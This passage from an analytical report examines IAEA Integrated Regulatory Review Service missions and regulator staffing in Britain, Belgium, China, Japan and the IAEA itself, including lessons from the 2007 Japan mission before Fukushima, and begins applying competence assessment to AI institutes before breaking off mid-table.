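The host also provides offices, local transport, interpreters and translations, and its staff may spend most of a year on the self-assessment. The regulators that lend reviewers do without some of their most experienced people for two weeks, plus preparation time.

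The European Union has helped pay for the service in its member states. The IAEA lists agreements with the European Commission for 2011–2015, 2016–2020 and 2021–2023. The money also supported training for reviewers, better self-assessment questionnaires and the 2018 guidelines.

### The action plan and the follow-up

After the mission, the host adds the team's recommendations and suggestions to the action plan it wrote during its self-assessment. In Lithuania, the nuclear regulator is preparing this plan with the radiation protection authority and will submit it to the government. The IAEA can send experts to help, but it cannot make a country carry out the plan.

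The follow-up mission is smaller and shorter than the original. Britain's involved seven experts from other countries, three IAEA staff and an observer (World Nuclear News, *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*), and lasted from 23 to 29 January 2024 (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom*, 2024). Latvia's took six days (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the Republic of Latvia*, 2024). Britain's follow-up came four years and three months after the original mission, so the four-year limit is not strict.

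The follow-up team checks each earlier recommendation and suggestion, and may add new ones. It can leave a finding open, close it because the host has finished the work, or close it "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion". The last option suits staffing problems because they take a long time to solve. If the invented regulator had revised its plan, secured the money and hired its recruits, the team could close the recommendation while some of them were still in training, trusting the regulator to keep them until they qualified.

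Follow-up reviewers use the same edition of the standards as the original team, so a host isn't judged against rules the IAEA has changed in the meantime. Any finding they leave open carries over to the next full mission, which may be six or more years away.

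## What missions have found about staffing, and what followed

Follow-up teams have closed recommendations about staff when the regulator had hired people or when it only had plans to. Both happened in Britain, where an IRRS team made recommendations on the staffing of three regulators in October 2019 and a second team checked the results in January 2024. Missions to Belgium, China, Japan and the IAEA's own regulator have also raised concerns about staff or money, though not always in a formal finding.

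### Britain's three staffing recommendations

Britain divides nuclear and radiation safety among 15 regulatory bodies. The three with staffing recommendations were the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which protects people who work with radiation outside nuclear sites; the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA), which regulates radioactive substances in Scotland; and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which oversees medical uses of radiation in England. ONR, which licenses nuclear power plants, was not among them. The table summarises the IAEA's account of the two visits.

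| Regulator | Evidence in 2019 | Recommendation | Situation in January 2024 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Could not inspect high-risk or lower-risk work often enough | Increase the number of both kinds of inspector | Five specialist inspectors, against a target of nine, and no increase in the others | Open |
| SEPA | Radioactive substances department 35% understaffed, with no competence framework, training programme or human resources plan | Develop the framework and the plans | Framework in use, no human resources plan, 10 of 31 posts vacant | Closed on the basis of progress |
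| CQC | Had difficulty inspecting every facility regularly | Allocate resources according to risk, and seek more inspectors | Staff increased from six to ten, with a new inspection strategy | Closed |

CQC came closest to doing what the 2019 team had asked. It analysed its needs in response to the recommendation, obtained money for four more people and had filled every post by August 2023. It also gathered data on each facility's activities and safety record so it could inspect the riskier ones more often. The new staff were still in training when the follow-up team arrived, but the team closed the recommendation because of the recruits and the inspection strategy. It did not wait to see whether CQC inspected facilities more often, which was the purpose of hiring the new staff.

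HSE had money too, but it could not find the people. Its managers agreed to pay for nine specialist inspectors for high-risk work, but after six recruitment campaigns HSE had fewer full-time equivalent staff than in 2019. Only three of its five specialists were fully competent, and the other two were in training. The number of inspections had hardly changed.

For lower-risk work, HSE had nine inspectors who spent only part of their time on radiation. Each did about ten radiation inspections a year, roughly 90 in total. HSE had no plans to add more inspectors while it reorganised, although the recommendation also covered this group.

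Even the target of nine specialists rests on two assumptions. HSE has many high-risk users to oversee, and its relatively few inspections before 2019 had found a high rate of non-compliance. HSE expected compliance to improve because users now have to submit a safety assessment before it gives consent for high-risk work. It also expected the same nine people to cover fusion energy, which it regulates in Britain. If either expectation is wrong, HSE could be short of inspectors even with all nine posts filled.

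### A recommendation closed with a third of the posts empty

SEPA's case is the hardest to interpret. In 2024 its radioactive substances unit was short of 10 of its 31 full-time equivalent staff, or 32%, partly because some employees worked reduced hours. The shortage was almost as large as in 2019, and the unit had lost experienced people since then. But the 2019 team had recommended a competence framework and plans rather than a number of recruits, and SEPA had made good progress on these. Its new framework specified the knowledge and skills each post needed, and managers used it in annual reviews to find gaps. SEPA had also compiled a directory of courses.

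SEPA still had no human resources plan, although the 2019 team had cited paragraph 4.11, which requires one. The follow-up team closed the recommendation because it was confident that SEPA would finish the plan, which SEPA expected to do "in due course".

Items closed in the same way can have very different amounts of work left, which the word "closed" alone does not show. The 2019 team had also suggested that Britain formally notify the IAEA of its commitment to guidance on disused radioactive sources. The follow-up team closed this suggestion "on the basis of progress made" when the letter only needed the Foreign Secretary's signature. When SEPA's item was closed in the same way, SEPA still had to write a plan and then recruit in a market where its previous advertisements had failed.

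SEPA coped with the vacancies by doing less, giving priority to new permits, changes to permits and cases of non-compliance. This is a sensible way to use scarce staff, but it weakens one of the tests reviewers use, which is whether a regulator completes its planned inspections. A regulator that can complete only 31 of 40 planned inspections could cut its plan to 31, complete them all and appear to have enough staff. SEPA thought the arrangement was untenable in the long run and expected it to start affecting industry within a few years.

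### Pay and the new recommendations

The follow-up team closed 19 of Britain's 24 recommendations, which suggests that most problems had been solved. But it also made four new ones, and three of them concern resources:

- The UK government and the devolved administrations should ensure that all the regulators have adequate staff and money.
- The UK government should make the necessary recruitment possible, including by offering competitive salaries for experts.
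- The Scottish government should do the same.

The second recommendation arose from HSE's difficulties and the third from SEPA's. HSE estimated that it paid about 25% less than industry and other regulators, mainly ONR. SEPA estimated the difference at around 30% for a similar post at England's Environment Agency, and higher at ONR and in industry. The IAEA attributes CQC's success in recruiting to its competitive salaries. Three regulators are too few to prove that pay made the difference, but HSE did not get applicants even with a recommendation and a budget.

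The team's recommendations on salaries concerned HSE and SEPA, which were competing for staff with ONR, which paid more. Press coverage of the follow-up gave the mistaken impression that ONR was the regulator struggling to recruit.

Raising pay at one regulator may just move the shortage elsewhere. The UK government told the team that regulators and industry were competing for a limited number of radiation protection specialists. If HSE matched ONR's salaries, it might fill its posts with people from SEPA. A country in this position also has to train more specialists. A working group of officials had begun to look at access to skills across the regulators.

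HSE and SEPA had both considered outside experts and ruled them out for core work. HSE believed that consultants would not meet IAEA expectations for higher-hazard activities. SEPA used outside support for some one-off projects, but feared that contracting out its main duties would encourage its own staff to leave and return as better-paid consultants. The team suggested that HSE reconsider, but someone at HSE would have to supervise the consultants, and with only three fully competent specialists, it had little time to do so.

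Another of the closures shows why the wording of a recommendation matters. The 2019 team had asked the UK government to publish its national safety policy in a single document. The government did so in 2021, and the follow-up team closed the recommendation. In it, the government stated that its legal framework ensured that all its regulators had sufficient financial and human resources. The follow-up team found reason to doubt this statement, having heard that some regulators had cut back their oversight because of vacancies and that the government had given them new duties without more money.

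### Belgium: a changing energy policy

Belgium's regulator is the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), which delegates safety assessments and many checks at nuclear sites to a subsidiary, Bel V. A team of 19 regulators from 18 countries, joined by IAEA staff and an observer from the European Commission, reviewed both organisations from 19 to 30 June 2023. Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission led the team and later led Britain's follow-up.

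Five reactors then supplied 46.4% of Belgium's electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium committed to nuclear safety, says IAEA*. Two others had already shut down under a 2003 law phasing out nuclear power, but the government was taking steps to keep the two newest running until 2035. The regulator therefore had to prepare for both closures and extensions without knowing how much of each to expect.

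The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Belgium* (2023) reports that about 75% of FANC's income came from taxes on existing facilities, particularly the power plants, so closing the plants would reduce it. The phase-out had also made recruitment harder and started a "drain of competences" from the agency. Yet the work was likely to become more varied, as FANC and Bel V expected to oversee the dismantling of seven reactors, the possible extension of two, a new type of research facility, underground waste disposal and perhaps small modular reactors.

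Four of the team's findings dealt with these problems:

| Addressed to | Kind | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Recommendation | Ensure in good time that FANC will have enough money to fulfil its mandate |
| Government | Recommendation | Make decisions early enough for the regulator to prepare for new work |
| Government | Suggestion | Consider adding financial resources, and a framework for research, to the national safety statement |
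| FANC | Suggestion | Consider completing its analysis of the competences it needs, and acting on the results |

The mission suggested that FANC complete its analysis of staff numbers and competences for the next ten years. FANC had begun the analysis in 2022 and expected to finish it in July 2023, the month after the mission. In the meantime, its training plan was not systematically based on what each position required.

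The visiting regulators also shared advice on keeping competent staff, since most had the same difficulty at home. They proposed flexible salaries, remote work, a competence profile for each position and recruiting from less closely related fields. Another suggestion was to replace a retiring senior specialist with several junior staff for the same money. This could work if the juniors arrived early enough to learn from the specialist. FANC already recruited up to two years ahead for some departures it could foresee.

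### What Belgium had changed by 2026

The follow-up took place from 23 to 27 March 2026, with six experts from other countries and three IAEA staff. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium's Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026) lists 8 of 17 recommendations and 14 of 15 suggestions as closed. The team praised FANC's human resource plan, its management of competence and its systematic approach to training for all staff. It also commended how FANC trains and formally appoints inspectors and publishes their names in the official gazette.

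The totals do not show the status of each finding, but FANC addressed the main staffing issues three weeks later at a review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In its slides, *10th Review Meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), FANC reported that it and Bel V had completed a competence analysis using SARCoN and updated their action plan for 2026. It described work on its financing model as "still on-going" and noted that the follow-up team had made a recommendation on this too.

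Other governments reached the same conclusion about FANC's funding. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Belgium* (2026) lists it as a challenge still open from the previous review meeting. Belgian law allows the state to give FANC grants, but the practical arrangements were not yet in place. Five of the seven reactors had permanently shut down by then, but a law of May 2025 had lifted the ban on new plants, so the regulator might need reactor specialists for much longer than expected in 2023.

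The two results probably differ because FANC could analyse its competences, write a plan and reorganise its training without outside approval, while only the government could decide how to replace the income from closed reactors. The situation was similar in Britain, where SEPA could write a competence framework but needed the Scottish government's agreement to pay higher salaries.

Belgium is also a named example of a regulator using SARCoN. The review report adds that FANC and Bel V took "appropriate actions to fill the gaps", but does not say how many gaps they found, how large they were or how many they closed. FANC put its own staff at about 150 and Bel V's at about 80 in 2026, but showing whether either had grown would require the equivalent figures for 2023. The Belgian evidence does establish that the regulator improved its planning and training, and that its long-term funding remained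 unsettled.

### China: a warning about growth

An IRRS team finished a 12-day mission to China on 11 July 2025. Mark Foy, a former chief executive of ONR, led 20 regulators from 17 countries, along with four IAEA staff and an observer from Japan. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the team watched the Chinese regulator oversee seven kinds of site, including a power plant, a fuel facility and a hospital.

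The team called for staffing to keep up with an industry that was growing rapidly. China had 59 reactors in operation, 32 under construction and another 21 planned, according to World Nuclear News. It had 32 in operation at the time of the previous IRRS visit, in 2016, so the operating fleet had grown by 84% in nine years. The regulator also had to oversee the reactors under construction.

These figures show why China needs more regulatory staff, but not how many more. The team also named the regulator's AI-based tools as a good practice because they made its decisions, oversight and knowledge management more efficient. Foy still expected that China would need to recruit and train "a significant number" of additional regulatory professionals in the coming years.

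His remark should not be recorded as a formal recommendation. The published accounts list four of the team's recommendations and suggestions, on emergency protection, inspection planning, safety culture and updating the rules, and none concerns staffing. The team and the regulator discussed the shortage of staff during the visit as one of two policy issues. Such a discussion can be frank without any finding that the host has breached a requirement.

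The IAEA also said that the team had recognised the Chinese government's "unequivocal support" for a strong regulator, including providing people and money. This is consistent with Foy's warning if the difficulty is finding and training specialists quickly enough, rather than getting the government to pay for them. A vice minister said that China would further strengthen its regulatory capabilities, but the published accounts include no recruitment target. China planned to publish the mission report and consider a follow-up later. The report's section on staffing would show whether the team made a formal finding and what evidence it had, such as staff numbers or delayed inspections.

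### The IAEA's own regulator

The IAEA has laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco that use radiation, and an internal regulator oversees them. From 30 September to 9 October 2024, ten senior regulators from ten countries reviewed this internal regulator, with two IAEA staff and an observer from Austria. Carl-Magnus Larsson led the team, which watched inspections at an insect pest laboratory in Seibersdorf.

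The team concluded that the regulatory programme was well established. It also told the IAEA to start a review of resourcing, to make sure the regulator had enough people and money to do its work sustainably. The review was to cover the resources needed to improve the regulatory framework and to develop the regulator's staff's competence.

This means that the IAEA needed to establish whether the resources were sufficient, which is weaker than a finding that the regulator had too few people. The announcement does not label each finding as a recommendation or a suggestion, but the review of resourcing was probably a recommendation. On another subject, the team said that the IAEA should "consider" formalising the regulator's independence, which is how a team words a suggestion. It did not use that qualification for the review of resourcing.

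The IAEA said it was committed to strengthening its framework. A follow-up team could properly close this item once the IAEA has finished the review, even if the review finds a shortage and nobody has yet been hired. The more useful questions would be how many staff the review called for and whether the IAEA's managers then paid for them.

### Japan: ten years between full missions

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority was less than four years old when it hosted its first IRRS mission in January 2016. The team recommended that the authority attract competent and experienced staff and develop their skills through training, research and international cooperation. It also recommended that Japan change the law so that inspections could be more effective.

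Japan amended the law in 2017 and introduced a new inspection system in 2020. The new system required inspectors to use more judgement and rely less on fixed checks. A regulator that gains broader powers may therefore need to reassess the competence of staff who were able to do their old jobs.

A second full mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026), the IAEA sent the report on 6 May, and the authority had put it online by 13 May. The staffing section is the place to look for progress since 2016. If the new team again asked the authority to attract experienced staff, then the training and recruitment since the first mission were not enough, possibly because the work had grown.

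### How often missions find shortages, and how often hosts fix them

Resources came up in all five cases, but they may not come up in every mission. These hosts are useful examples partly because their missions dealt with staff or money. Lithuania's 2026 mission may be an exception. VATESI, the country's nuclear regulator, said in its summary of the results that the experts had found no significant non-conformities. It noted the need for closer cooperation with the radiation protection authority and did not mention a lack of staff. The full report may still contain a minor finding on staffing, since the summary leaves out most of the 13 recommendations and suggestions.

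Britain and Belgium have both had follow-up missions, so it is possible to compare how many of their findings were closed.

| | Britain | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Time between missions | 4 years 3 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Recommendations closed | 19 of 24 (79%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Suggestions closed | 10 of 19 (53%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |

Together, Britain and Belgium closed 27 of 41 recommendations (66%) and 24 of 34 suggestions (71%). Two countries are too few to reliably estimate the rates for the roughly 150 missions since 2006. The figures also don't show that Britain was better at carrying out recommendations, because it had 18 months longer and its recommendations were different. Several of Belgium's called for new regulations, which can take years to pass.

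An open suggestion may also reflect a disagreement. In 2019 the team suggested HSE consider collecting data on workers' radiation doses more often. HSE considered it and decided the extra burden was not worthwhile, because employers already had to report overexposures. The follow-up team left the suggestion open because HSE had not improved the database. By contrast, HSE's open recommendation on inspectors concerned a shortage that HSE was trying to fix.

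The overall rates are even less informative about staffing alone. Follow-up teams closed two of the three British staffing recommendations, but CQC, which had hired the people it needed, was the only one of the three regulators that had increased its staff. The teams closed SEPA's recommendation even though about a third of the agency's posts were empty.

To tell whether a staffing problem has been solved, a reader therefore needs figures from both visits: how many posts the regulator had, how many were filled, how many of the staff were fully trained, and how much of the necessary work they completed. For HSE, these figures show a shortage of four specialists and two more who could not yet work independently. They also show when a plan has had no results. A new human resources plan is an achievement for a regulator that had none, but five years later it should have led to some recruitment.

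### Whether the missions caused the changes

CQC provides the best evidence that a mission led to more staff. The follow-up team recorded that CQC had carried out its analysis to address the recommendations, and that the analysis had resulted in the increase. CQC might have asked for more inspectors anyway, because it already knew it was having trouble inspecting every facility. But it is clear that the recommendations came first, followed by the analysis, the funding and then the recruitment.

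In other cases the host had identified the problem before the reviewers arrived. SEPA had noted in its self-assessment that it lacked a competence framework, and FANC was already analysing its competences. FANC and Bel V had started a project to build competence in 2014, because they expected to oversee the decommissioning of power plants. The 2023 mission therefore did not start this work, though it may have sped it up or made it harder to abandon.

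Outside events can also bring about what a team recommended. After the team asked the Belgian government to make timely decisions on nuclear energy, the government reached a final agreement with the plant operator, ENGIE, in December 2023 to run two reactors for another ten years. In its slides for the April 2026 meeting, ENGIE attributed the change of policy to the war in Ukraine and the need for a secure energy supply, and the negotiations had begun before the mission. The decision made it easier for FANC to plan, but it would be hard to credit the reviewers with it.

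The effect of a mission on pay is especially hard to isolate. HSE began a review of its salaries in 2021, two years after the first mission, partly to recruit and keep radiation specialists. Ministers at the Department for Work and Pensions approved the case in December 2023, but it still needed a Cabinet Office minister's approval when the follow-up team arrived. The mission's recommendation may have helped HSE make its case, but failed recruitment campaigns were a strong argument on their own.

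Comparing a regulator before and after a mission cannot show whether the mission caused a change in staffing, because no one can observe what the regulator would have done without it. Comparing hosts with countries that have never hosted a mission would not be much better, since governments that invite reviewers may already be more willing to spend money on regulation. Internal records would provide more direct evidence. If they showed that a finance ministry refused a request for new inspectors before a mission and approved it afterwards, citing the mission's recommendation, then the mission probably made the difference.

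## How far a mission's judgement can be trusted

A government can carry out every recommendation from an IRRS mission and still have a weak regulator if the reviewers misjudged how many staff the regulator needed or how competent its staff were. The hardest test of reviewers' judgement is the mission to Japan in June 2007, less than four years before the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant.

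### The 2007 mission to Japan

Japan reorganised its nuclear regulators after a 1999 accident at a fuel plant killed two workers, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated power plants. It belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear energy. A technical support organisation, JNES, carried out some of NISA's inspections. The Nuclear Safety Commission wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing reviews.

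Ten experts from nine countries and two IAEA staff reviewed NISA from 25 to 30 June 2007. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team. The team's report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), lists about 350 people working on nuclear safety at NISA, 460 at JNES and 110 at the commission.

The team did not say whether these 920 people were enough. It recommended that NISA write a workforce plan showing the minimum staff it needed, and base its budget requests on that plan. The government was then cutting administrative posts by 5% over five years, so NISA needed a way to justify its staffing levels.

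The team was more positive about competence. It named NISA's recruitment and training as a good practice that allowed the agency to "achieve and maintain high technical competence". It also recommended that inspectors learn more about how plants operate, and suggested that NISA reconsider the civil service rule that moved staff to a new job every two or three years.

The team was more critical in the chapter on inspection. It wrote that inspectors had limited expertise in operational safety, and that job rotation made it hard for them to gain experience. Someone who read only the good practice would have formed a much better impression of NISA's staff than someone who read both chapters.

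Japan did not request a follow-up mission before the accident, so no team came back to ask whether NISA had written its workforce plan.

### What investigators found after the accident

In a table in the second technical volume of *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the IAEA compared the mission's findings with what it had since learned about the Japanese regulators. The table also includes a quoted judgement on Japan's laws by an independent commission that the Japanese parliament set up.

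| Subject | The team in 2007 | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Staff competence | Good practice, with a suggestion to reconsider job rotation | Job rotation and budget pressure had limited it |
| Laws | Good practice: Japan kept updating them | A "patchwork", outdated and in some cases obsolete (parliamentary commission) |
| Independence | NISA was "effectively independent", but the law could be clearer | NISA lacked legal independence from those promoting nuclear energy |
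| Division of roles | Recommendation to clarify the roles of NISA and the commission | The complex arrangement appears to have hampered regulation |
| Inspectors' access to plants | Recommendation to allow inspections at any time | The law still restricted access in 2011 |
| Accidents worse than the plant's design allows for | Suggestion to continue developing a systematic approach | No sign that the suggestion led to further efforts |
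| Ten-yearly safety reviews | Suggestion that operators report all their conclusions to NISA | Operators still did not have to, which may have helped them and NISA to overlook new evidence on tsunamis |

The parliamentary commission criticised the regulators' staff more harshly than the IAEA did. It concluded in 2012 that the regulators lacked the expertise to supervise the operators, and that this had helped the industry capture its regulators. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that several other investigations also blamed collusion between regulators and industry.

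The 2007 team seems to have missed the collusion between NISA and the power companies. It described NISA's programme for managing relationships, which included meetings between NISA's head and the companies' presidents, as best practice. The team suggested that relations stay formal, but it also had the impression that NISA overruled operators instead of listening to them, and it encouraged more trust between the two. Later investigations found that they were already too close.

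On most other subjects, the team had noticed the problem but underestimated it. It made at least 26 recommendations and suggestions, and gave high priority to five of them. Those five covered subjects including the workforce plan and the division of roles, but not inspectors' access, severe accidents or job rotation.

### What the Japanese case can establish

A better mission might not have prevented the accident. IRRS teams do not judge whether a plant is safe, and nobody had asked this one to check the height of the sea wall at Fukushima. The operator, TEPCO, was slow to reassess the tsunami risk and had not finished when the tsunami came.

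Hindsight bias, which the IAEA warns of in its study of the accident, can also distort judgements of the mission. Anyone who knows about Fukushima will single out the suggestion on severe accidents and wonder why the team did not press it harder. In 2007 it was one of at least 17 suggestions, and the team could not have known which would matter most.

Finally, Japan is a single case, studied because an accident followed, so it can't show how often teams overrate a regulator's staff. To estimate that, someone would have to check a large sample of missions, including missions to countries that have had no accident, against independent evidence of what the staff could do.

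A team of senior regulators praised the technical competence of an agency whose competence the IAEA itself later described as limited. This one case is enough to show that praise from a mission does not prove that a regulator's staff are good enough. The team's specific criticisms were much more reliable, since later investigators confirmed nearly all of them.

### The host chooses the scope

A government may keep reviewers away from its weak points, because a mission takes place only at its request and on terms it has agreed to. The 2007 mission to Japan did not cover radiation protection or emergency preparedness, and four years later Japan had to evacuate more than 100,000 people after the Fukushima accident.

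The IAEA has since made this harder with its "limited-scope" label. Japan's next mission, in 2016, covered emergency preparedness, research reactors, waste and radiation sources as well as power plants, according to the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016).

However, a narrow scope does not explain the misjudgement about staff, because NISA's personnel were within the scope in 2007 and the team discussed them with the agency as a policy issue. The need for an invitation may matter more for which countries are reviewed at all. A government that knows its regulator is badly understaffed, and doesn't intend to pay for more people, has little reason to invite a mission.

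### The reviewers are fellow regulators

Reviewers may go easy on a host whose staff could one day review them. Regulators do take both roles. France hosted the first full-scope IRRS mission in 2006, and the head of its regulator led the team to Japan the next year. A senior regulator from another country now leads each team, whereas an IAEA employee always did under the service that preceded the IRRS, according to IAEA guidelines (2002).

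The usual defence of peer review is that only people who have done the work can judge it. A management consultant could count vacancies but might not notice that an inspector had asked a plant manager the wrong question. Regulators would also find it hard to keep a bargain to go easy on each other, because the whole team agrees on the findings and its members come from many countries. The British missions suggest that teams can be blunt. The 2024 team told the UK government to offer competitive salaries, which ministers probably did not want to hear.

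A subtler risk is that visiting regulators share the assumptions of the regulator they review. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, wrote in his foreword to the summary volume of *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that people in Japan widely assumed its plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable, and that Japanese regulators had not challenged this assumption. The foreign regulators who reviewed Japan in 2007 did not challenge it much either. They recorded that Japan had no legal rules on accidents beyond what a plant was designed to withstand because it considered its plants safe enough, and they responded with a suggestion that NISA continue its work on the subject.

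Adding one or two reviewers from outside nuclear regulation, such as an aviation safety regulator or a public auditor, might help. They would know less about reactors but might question things that nuclear regulators take for granted. There seems to be no published research on whether teams are more lenient towards countries that have reviewed, or will soon review, the team members' own regulators.

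### A team has about two weeks

The 2007 team had even less time, with six days for eight subjects and 12 policy discussions. A smaller group had spent four days preparing in Tokyo that February. The 2016 mission lasted 13 days but had far more to cover.

A mission can answer some questions about staff in a short visit, because the documents the host sends in advance show vacancies and missed inspections. In 2007, a mission found within six days that rotation was weakening the inspectors' expertise.

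It is much harder to find out in this time how good the staff are. The 2007 team watched an inspection at one plant, but its report describes no test of anyone's work. The report's statement about high technical competence appears under requirements on training, and is supported by evidence of how NISA recruited and trained people. Good training makes competence more likely, but the team only inferred that competence from the training programme.

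A third week would help only if reviewers spent it differently. They could, for example, take three of the regulator's completed safety reviews and ask an outside specialist to repeat part of each. If the specialist found serious errors that the regulator's staff had missed, the reviewers would have direct evidence that the staff lacked competence. This would cost more, and the host would have to agree to it.

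### Diplomatic wording

An IRRS report goes to a government that invited the team and will decide whether to act, so reviewers have reasons to be polite. In 2007, the team reviewing Japan called its legal framework "comprehensive" in the first of three main findings at the front of the report. On independence, the team wrote only that the law could reflect the situation "more clearly in future", which a busy minister could have read as a suggestion about wording.

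Polite wording has advantages too. Staff are more likely to admit to a problem if they do not expect the report to be harsh, and much of a mission's evidence comes from what they say. A recommendation still signals a breach of a requirement, however politely the team words it.

But this protects readers only if the team chooses the right category. In 2007 the team made only a suggestion about independence, because it believed that NISA met the requirement in practice. It also made only a suggestion about job rotation, although rotation affected the competence of the whole agency. Stronger adjectives would not have corrected either judgement. Readers can check for softening by comparing each finding with the observations before it. If the observations describe late reviews and inexperienced inspectors, but the finding is only that the regulator should "consider" an improvement, the team may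 have been too gentle.

### No common measure

The IAEA states in its 2018 guidelines that there is "no absolute measure" of adequacy. It held this view before the IRRS existed. In its 2002 guidelines, the agency wrote that it was "neither realistic nor proper" to expect an international group to pass absolute judgement on a national regulator. Its reasons were that countries differ too much in their reactors and legal systems, and that each is responsible for its own safety.

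A team can establish without a scale that a regulator has no human resources plan. Judging a matter of degree, such as whether staff are "sufficient", is harder. The 2024 team closed its recommendation to Scotland's SEPA despite the vacancies there, and another team could reasonably have left it open. No published study seems to have measured how often teams would disagree in such cases. Such a study would require two teams to review the same regulator separately, or at least to classify the same evidence.

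The nearest thing to a repeated measurement comes from Japan. The 2007 team found that inspectors were not free to go where they wanted at any time, and the 2016 team found the same under a new regulator. This is some evidence of consistency, though not from independent observers. The 2016 team could read the earlier report, and its leader, Philippe Jamet, had given the closing remarks at the 2007 mission as an IAEA director.

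Research on scientific journals has found that reviewers of the same manuscript often disagree about whether to publish it, which gives some reason for caution about a mission's judgement. IRRS reviewers may well agree more often, because they discuss their findings every day and judge against detailed standards. An easy way to test this would be to give several groups at a reviewer training course the same documents and ask each group whether the evidence on staffing called for a recommendation, a suggestion or neither.

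### Research on whether missions work

The IAEA claims that an expert peer review against its standards gives "a good indication" of how effective a country's regulatory oversight is. It analysed the results of its own missions from 2006 to 2010, wrote two reports on those from 2006 to 2013, and held meetings in 2014 and 2015 on how effective and efficient missions were. It used this work and feedback from participants to revise its guidelines.

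Studies like these can show which problems teams find most often and what participants would like to change, but not whether the teams were right or whether the hosts became safer. No independent study appears to have measured the effect of IRRS missions on accidents, staff numbers or budgets.

Accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of a mission's effect, but staff numbers and budgets could be used instead. All European Union members have to invite peer reviews, and they do so in different years. A researcher could therefore compare changes in staff at regulators that have just hosted a mission with changes at those that have yet to host one. The comparison would be imperfect because governments choose the year, but it would need only figures that many regulators already publish.

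### Nothing compels a government to act

The IAEA said in 2002 that the host alone decides whether to carry out a mission's findings, and that has not changed. In Japan, for example, a mission team recommended a workforce plan to support NISA's budget requests. Three years later, in the 2010 fiscal year, NISA's budget was 12% lower than the year before, according to the IAEA.

The recommendation on inspectors' access fared no better. Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016) reported that Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the 2016 team, said the 2007 mission had raised the issue but Japan never took action. This is slightly too harsh, because a revised ministerial order made inspections more flexible in 2009. But inspectors did not gain free access until the new inspection system began in 2020, 13 years after the original recommendation.

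Japan responded much faster to the 2016 mission. Within months, its new regulator said it would revise the law and increase the size and competence of its staff, and planned to send five inspectors to the United States for training, according to Insurance Journal. It also started new courses for inspectors, according to the Japanese industry association JAIF, and invited a follow-up team in January 2020. Nothing compelled Japan to act this time either. The main difference was probably that the accident had discredited the old regulators and given their successor a reason to show that it listened.

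The IAEA could not make its findings binding, because states regard nuclear safety as their own responsibility and many would stop inviting missions. It can, however, make inaction visible. When a report is published, journalists, members of parliament and other governments can ask what happened to each recommendation, and they can learn the answer from a follow-up mission. In the years before the Fukushima accident, Japan had a published report but no follow-up mission.

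### Countries that have not been reviewed recently

Most countries with nuclear power plants have hosted at least one mission, including the three large countries that people most often suspect of not taking part.

| Country | Full mission | Follow-up | Next full mission due on a ten-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2009 | 2013 | 2019 |
| United States | 2010 | 2014 | 2020 |
| India | 2015 | 2022 | 2025 |

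None of the three is known to have hosted a second full mission, although the IAEA may have scheduled one since. Russia and the United States have gone the longest without a review of any kind, at more than ten years. The American mission was also narrow, concentrating on operating power reactors. Argentina and Brazil, which have run power reactors for decades, appear not to have hosted any IRRS mission by the mid-2020s.

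A regulator can have enough staff even if a mission is missing or overdue. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, answers to Congress and publishes detailed budgets, so outsiders can learn a good deal about its workforce without a mission. But they can learn little about its current staff from a mission report written in 2010. Many of the people interviewed for that report will have retired, and the regulator now has to review new reactor designs that were not part of its work then.

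## What a competence assessment of an AI institute would measure

Some governments have set up AI institutes, which test advanced AI systems or supervise the companies that build them. These institutes have no counterpart to Requirement 18, and no international body appears to have defined what their staff must be able to do. SARCoN could still be a starting point, because it begins with whatever functions national law gives an organization, and the IAEA expects each regulator to adapt the questionnaires to its own situation.

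### Three bodies with different functions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models, studies their risks and advises the British government. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's web page on the centre lists its functions, which include testing models for national security risks and helping industry to write voluntary standards. Neither body can give orders to a developer, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Companies let them test models by agreement.

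The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to a nuclear regulator. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, request information from the companies that provide them, and apply sanctions. Requests for information and, where necessary, access to models became mandatory in August 2026, according to an answer from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reported by Agence Europe. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

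These functions determine which competences each body needs. Staff at the AI Office may have to gather evidence for a fine and defend the fine in court. Nobody at AISI has to do this, so weak enforcement skills would be a gap at the AI Office but not at AISI. If a draft bill became law, the American centre would license the organizations that audit AI models, and it would need staff who can judge licence applications.

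The American centre also has a function that the Convention on Nuclear Safety would keep separate from a nuclear regulator. NIST expects the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, and to help the United States dominate international standards. This breaks no rule because the centre is not a regulator, but a reviewer would have to examine its independence separately from its staff's competence.

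### Staff, money and recruitment

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
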